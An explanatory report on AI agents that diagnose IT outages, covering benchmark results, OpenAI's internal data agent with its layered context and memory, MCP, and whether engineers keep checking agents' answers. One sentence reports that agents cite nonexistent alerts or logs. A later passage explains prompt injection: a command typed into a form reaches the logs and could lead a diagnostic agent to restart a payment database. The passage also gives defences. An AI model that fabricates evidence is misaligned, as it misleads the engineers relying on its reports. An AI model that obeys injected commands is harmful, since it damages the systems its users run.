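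A company cannot assume that the agent that performs best elsewhere will perform best on its own systems. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu (2026) chose between diagnosis methods using their scores on other systems and picked the worse method for up to 5 of 11 systems. In one case, the chosen method scored 24.8 percentage points lower than the better one. Most benchmarks use recorded data or one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) instead keeps a live system running while faults overlap, some of them from newly released code, which is closer to the problem of identifying a recent change.

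### What context adds to a diagnosis

OpenRCA includes one small test of whether engineers' knowledge helps models. While building the benchmark, engineers picked out 53 of its 1,263 types of metric as especially useful for finding causes. Xu and colleagues tested six models with this selection and with an equal number of metrics drawn at random from across the files. Scores on the benchmark's website, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), show that all six solved more cases with the engineers' selection, but only by 2 to 10 cases out of 335. GPT-4o gained the most, from 11 to 21. These models solved few cases with either set, so the gain may be different for current models.

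In an example from Huang and colleagues, a telecom system slowed down at about 02:15, and an agent attributed the problem to a network-error counter because it had jumped the most. The real cause was an overloaded processor in another part of the system, where use had risen by a smaller amount from almost nothing. Someone who had worked with the system for a few months would probably have disregarded the counter, because it is always erratic under load.

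They then built OpsHarness, software that gives an agent instructions for diagnosis, a profile of the system, lessons from past diagnoses and ready-made tools. Average accuracy across four models and two benchmarks rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. The agent received everything at once, so it is unclear how much of this large gain came from knowledge of the system and how much from the tools. To measure the value of a record of recent changes, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same outages with and without it.

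Some errors have nothing to do with missing context, and more documents would not fix them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) observed that OpenRCA's original agent often left files unopened and settled on the first anomaly it found. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which tested open models, lists citing nonexistent alerts or logs as a type of reasoning failure.

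Human engineers also need context from earlier incidents. At a cloud company that Huang and colleagues studied, an engineer saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was the problem. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it had not helped. The cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere. The engineer noted that session counts were an unreliable sign, and six days later quickly found the cause of another alert by checking the processors first.

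Microsoft keeps more than 4,000 troubleshooting guides. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that attaching the right guide cut the average time to contain a serious incident from about 18 hours to 13. But incidents that already have a guide have probably happened before and may be easier to fix anyway.

*Diviner* (2026) applies the same practice to an agent. For one type of incident, experts wrote down the checks they would make, and staff corrected the list after each new case. After several rounds, the agent traced later incidents to their source within minutes. The agent had to run the checks on current data and could not treat a past case as proof. Without this rule, the engineer's lesson about processors would mislead anyone the next time the database really did fail.

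### OpenAI's data agent, layer by layer

OpenAI's staff use an agent to answer questions about the company's own data, such as how many people used a product last week. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe a platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. Many of its tables look alike. One employee complained that some include logged-out users and some do not, and that telling them apart took "tons of time". The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, draws on six layers of context:

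| Layer | What it supplies | How it stays current |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, links between tables, past queries | Daily update |
| Staff descriptions | What a table means and its known problems | Staff revise them |
| Code | How the program that builds a table selects its data | Automatic refresh |
| Company documents | Launches, outages, code names, definitions | Staff write new ones |
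| Memory | Corrections from earlier conversations | Users save and edit notes |
| Live queries | What a table contains now | Run when needed |

The third layer exists because two tables can have the same columns but different contents. For example, the code can show that a table covers only traffic from ChatGPT itself. The fourth can explain misleading numbers. When somebody asked why connector use had dipped in December, the agent found that a logging fault since 13 November had caused an undercount. From the tables alone, the dip would have looked like a loss of interest.

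Memory is for facts that the other layers are unlikely to contain. In one case, the agent could not pick out one experiment's data because doing so required an exact piece of text from the experiment's settings. After a user corrects such an error, the agent offers to save the correction for that user or for everyone. As with technicians' feedback on alerts, staff record a fact when its absence causes a problem.

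Xu, Suresh and Tang illustrate the effect with one question about daily users of image generation. The agent took 1 minute 22 seconds with memory, but was still working after more than 22 minutes without it. This is a single example that the developers chose. They regularly test the agent against queries that staff wrote by hand, but they do not publish its accuracy. Tang told VentureBeat that almost every team used the agent, which suggests that staff find it useful but does not show how often it is right.

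Employees can reach the agent from several programs, some of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Without a common standard, developers would need to write a separate connection for every pair of application and data source. A company might set up an MCP server for its maintenance log. The server sends the application a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. When the model selects a tool, the application sends the request to the server and places the result in the model's input. MCP standardises only this connection, and does not ensure that the log is complete or determine when the model consults it.

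### The costs of supplying more

More context can make an agent less accurate. OpenAI's team at first gave its data agent all the tools. Those with overlapping functions confused the agent, so the team removed or merged some. Detailed step-by-step instructions also made results worse, because questions that looked similar often needed different steps.

Agents that investigate an incident for longer do not necessarily diagnose it better. When ITBench-AA launched, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated for too long tended to list symptoms as causes. But these are different models, so the extra steps may be a sign of a weaker model rather than the reason for its errors.

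Stored notes also go out of date. Suppose that after the logging fault, an employee saves a shared note to take connector counts from a new table. A year later, another team changes what that table counts. A live query would show if the table were empty, but it would not reveal the change if the numbers still looked plausible. The old note would then cause the same error for every user. A date and a named owner on each note would at least give somebody a reason to review it.

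Wider access creates a security risk. OpenAI's data agent lets users query only tables they already have permission to see. A shared memory needs its own check, because a note that one employee saves for everyone could reveal something from a restricted table.

Permissions do not solve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and can treat data as instructions. Logs often include text from outsiders, such as the name a visitor types into a form. If a visitor types a command to restart the payment database, an agent reading the logs to investigate an outage might carry it out, and the engineer it is working for may well have permission to restart that database.

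A company can limit the damage by giving diagnostic agents read-only tools and requiring a person to approve any change. *Diviner* restricts agents to registered tools and leaves humans in charge of repairs and shared knowledge. An approval step helps only if the person examines the request, which takes time during an outage.

### Whether engineers keep checking

Little evidence exists on how on-call engineers respond after an agent gives them a wrong diagnosis. METR's first trial comes closest, but it studied developers writing code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and 75% said they read every line of code it wrote. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers still used AI on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it.

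This looks more like the chemical plant experiment that included a quick cross-check than like a cry-wolf effect. The developers caught many of the AI's errors but misjudged whether using it was worthwhile. They did each task only once, so they could not compare how long it took with and without AI. METR (2026) also surveyed people in 2026 about how much AI speeds up their work, but warns that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately.

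A quick check can let an agent save time even when most of its diagnoses are wrong. Suppose an engineer working alone needs 40 minutes to find a cause and can check the agent's answer in five. Using the agent then takes an average of 5 + (1 − p) × 40 minutes, where p is the share of diagnoses that are right, so it saves time if more than one diagnosis in eight is right. Now suppose there is no quick check, and a wrong repair wastes half an hour before anyone notices, as it did at the cloud company. The average is then (1 − p) × 70 minutes, and the agent saves time only if it is right more than about 43% of the time.

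The best agents pass the lower threshold easily and the higher one by a modest margin on the harder benchmarks. An agent that links each claim to the log or metric behind it is therefore useful at a much lower accuracy than one that only names a cause. But the links have to support the answer, because if an agent names the right service for the wrong reason, an engineer who checks the evidence may reject the correct diagnosis and spend the 40 minutes anyway.
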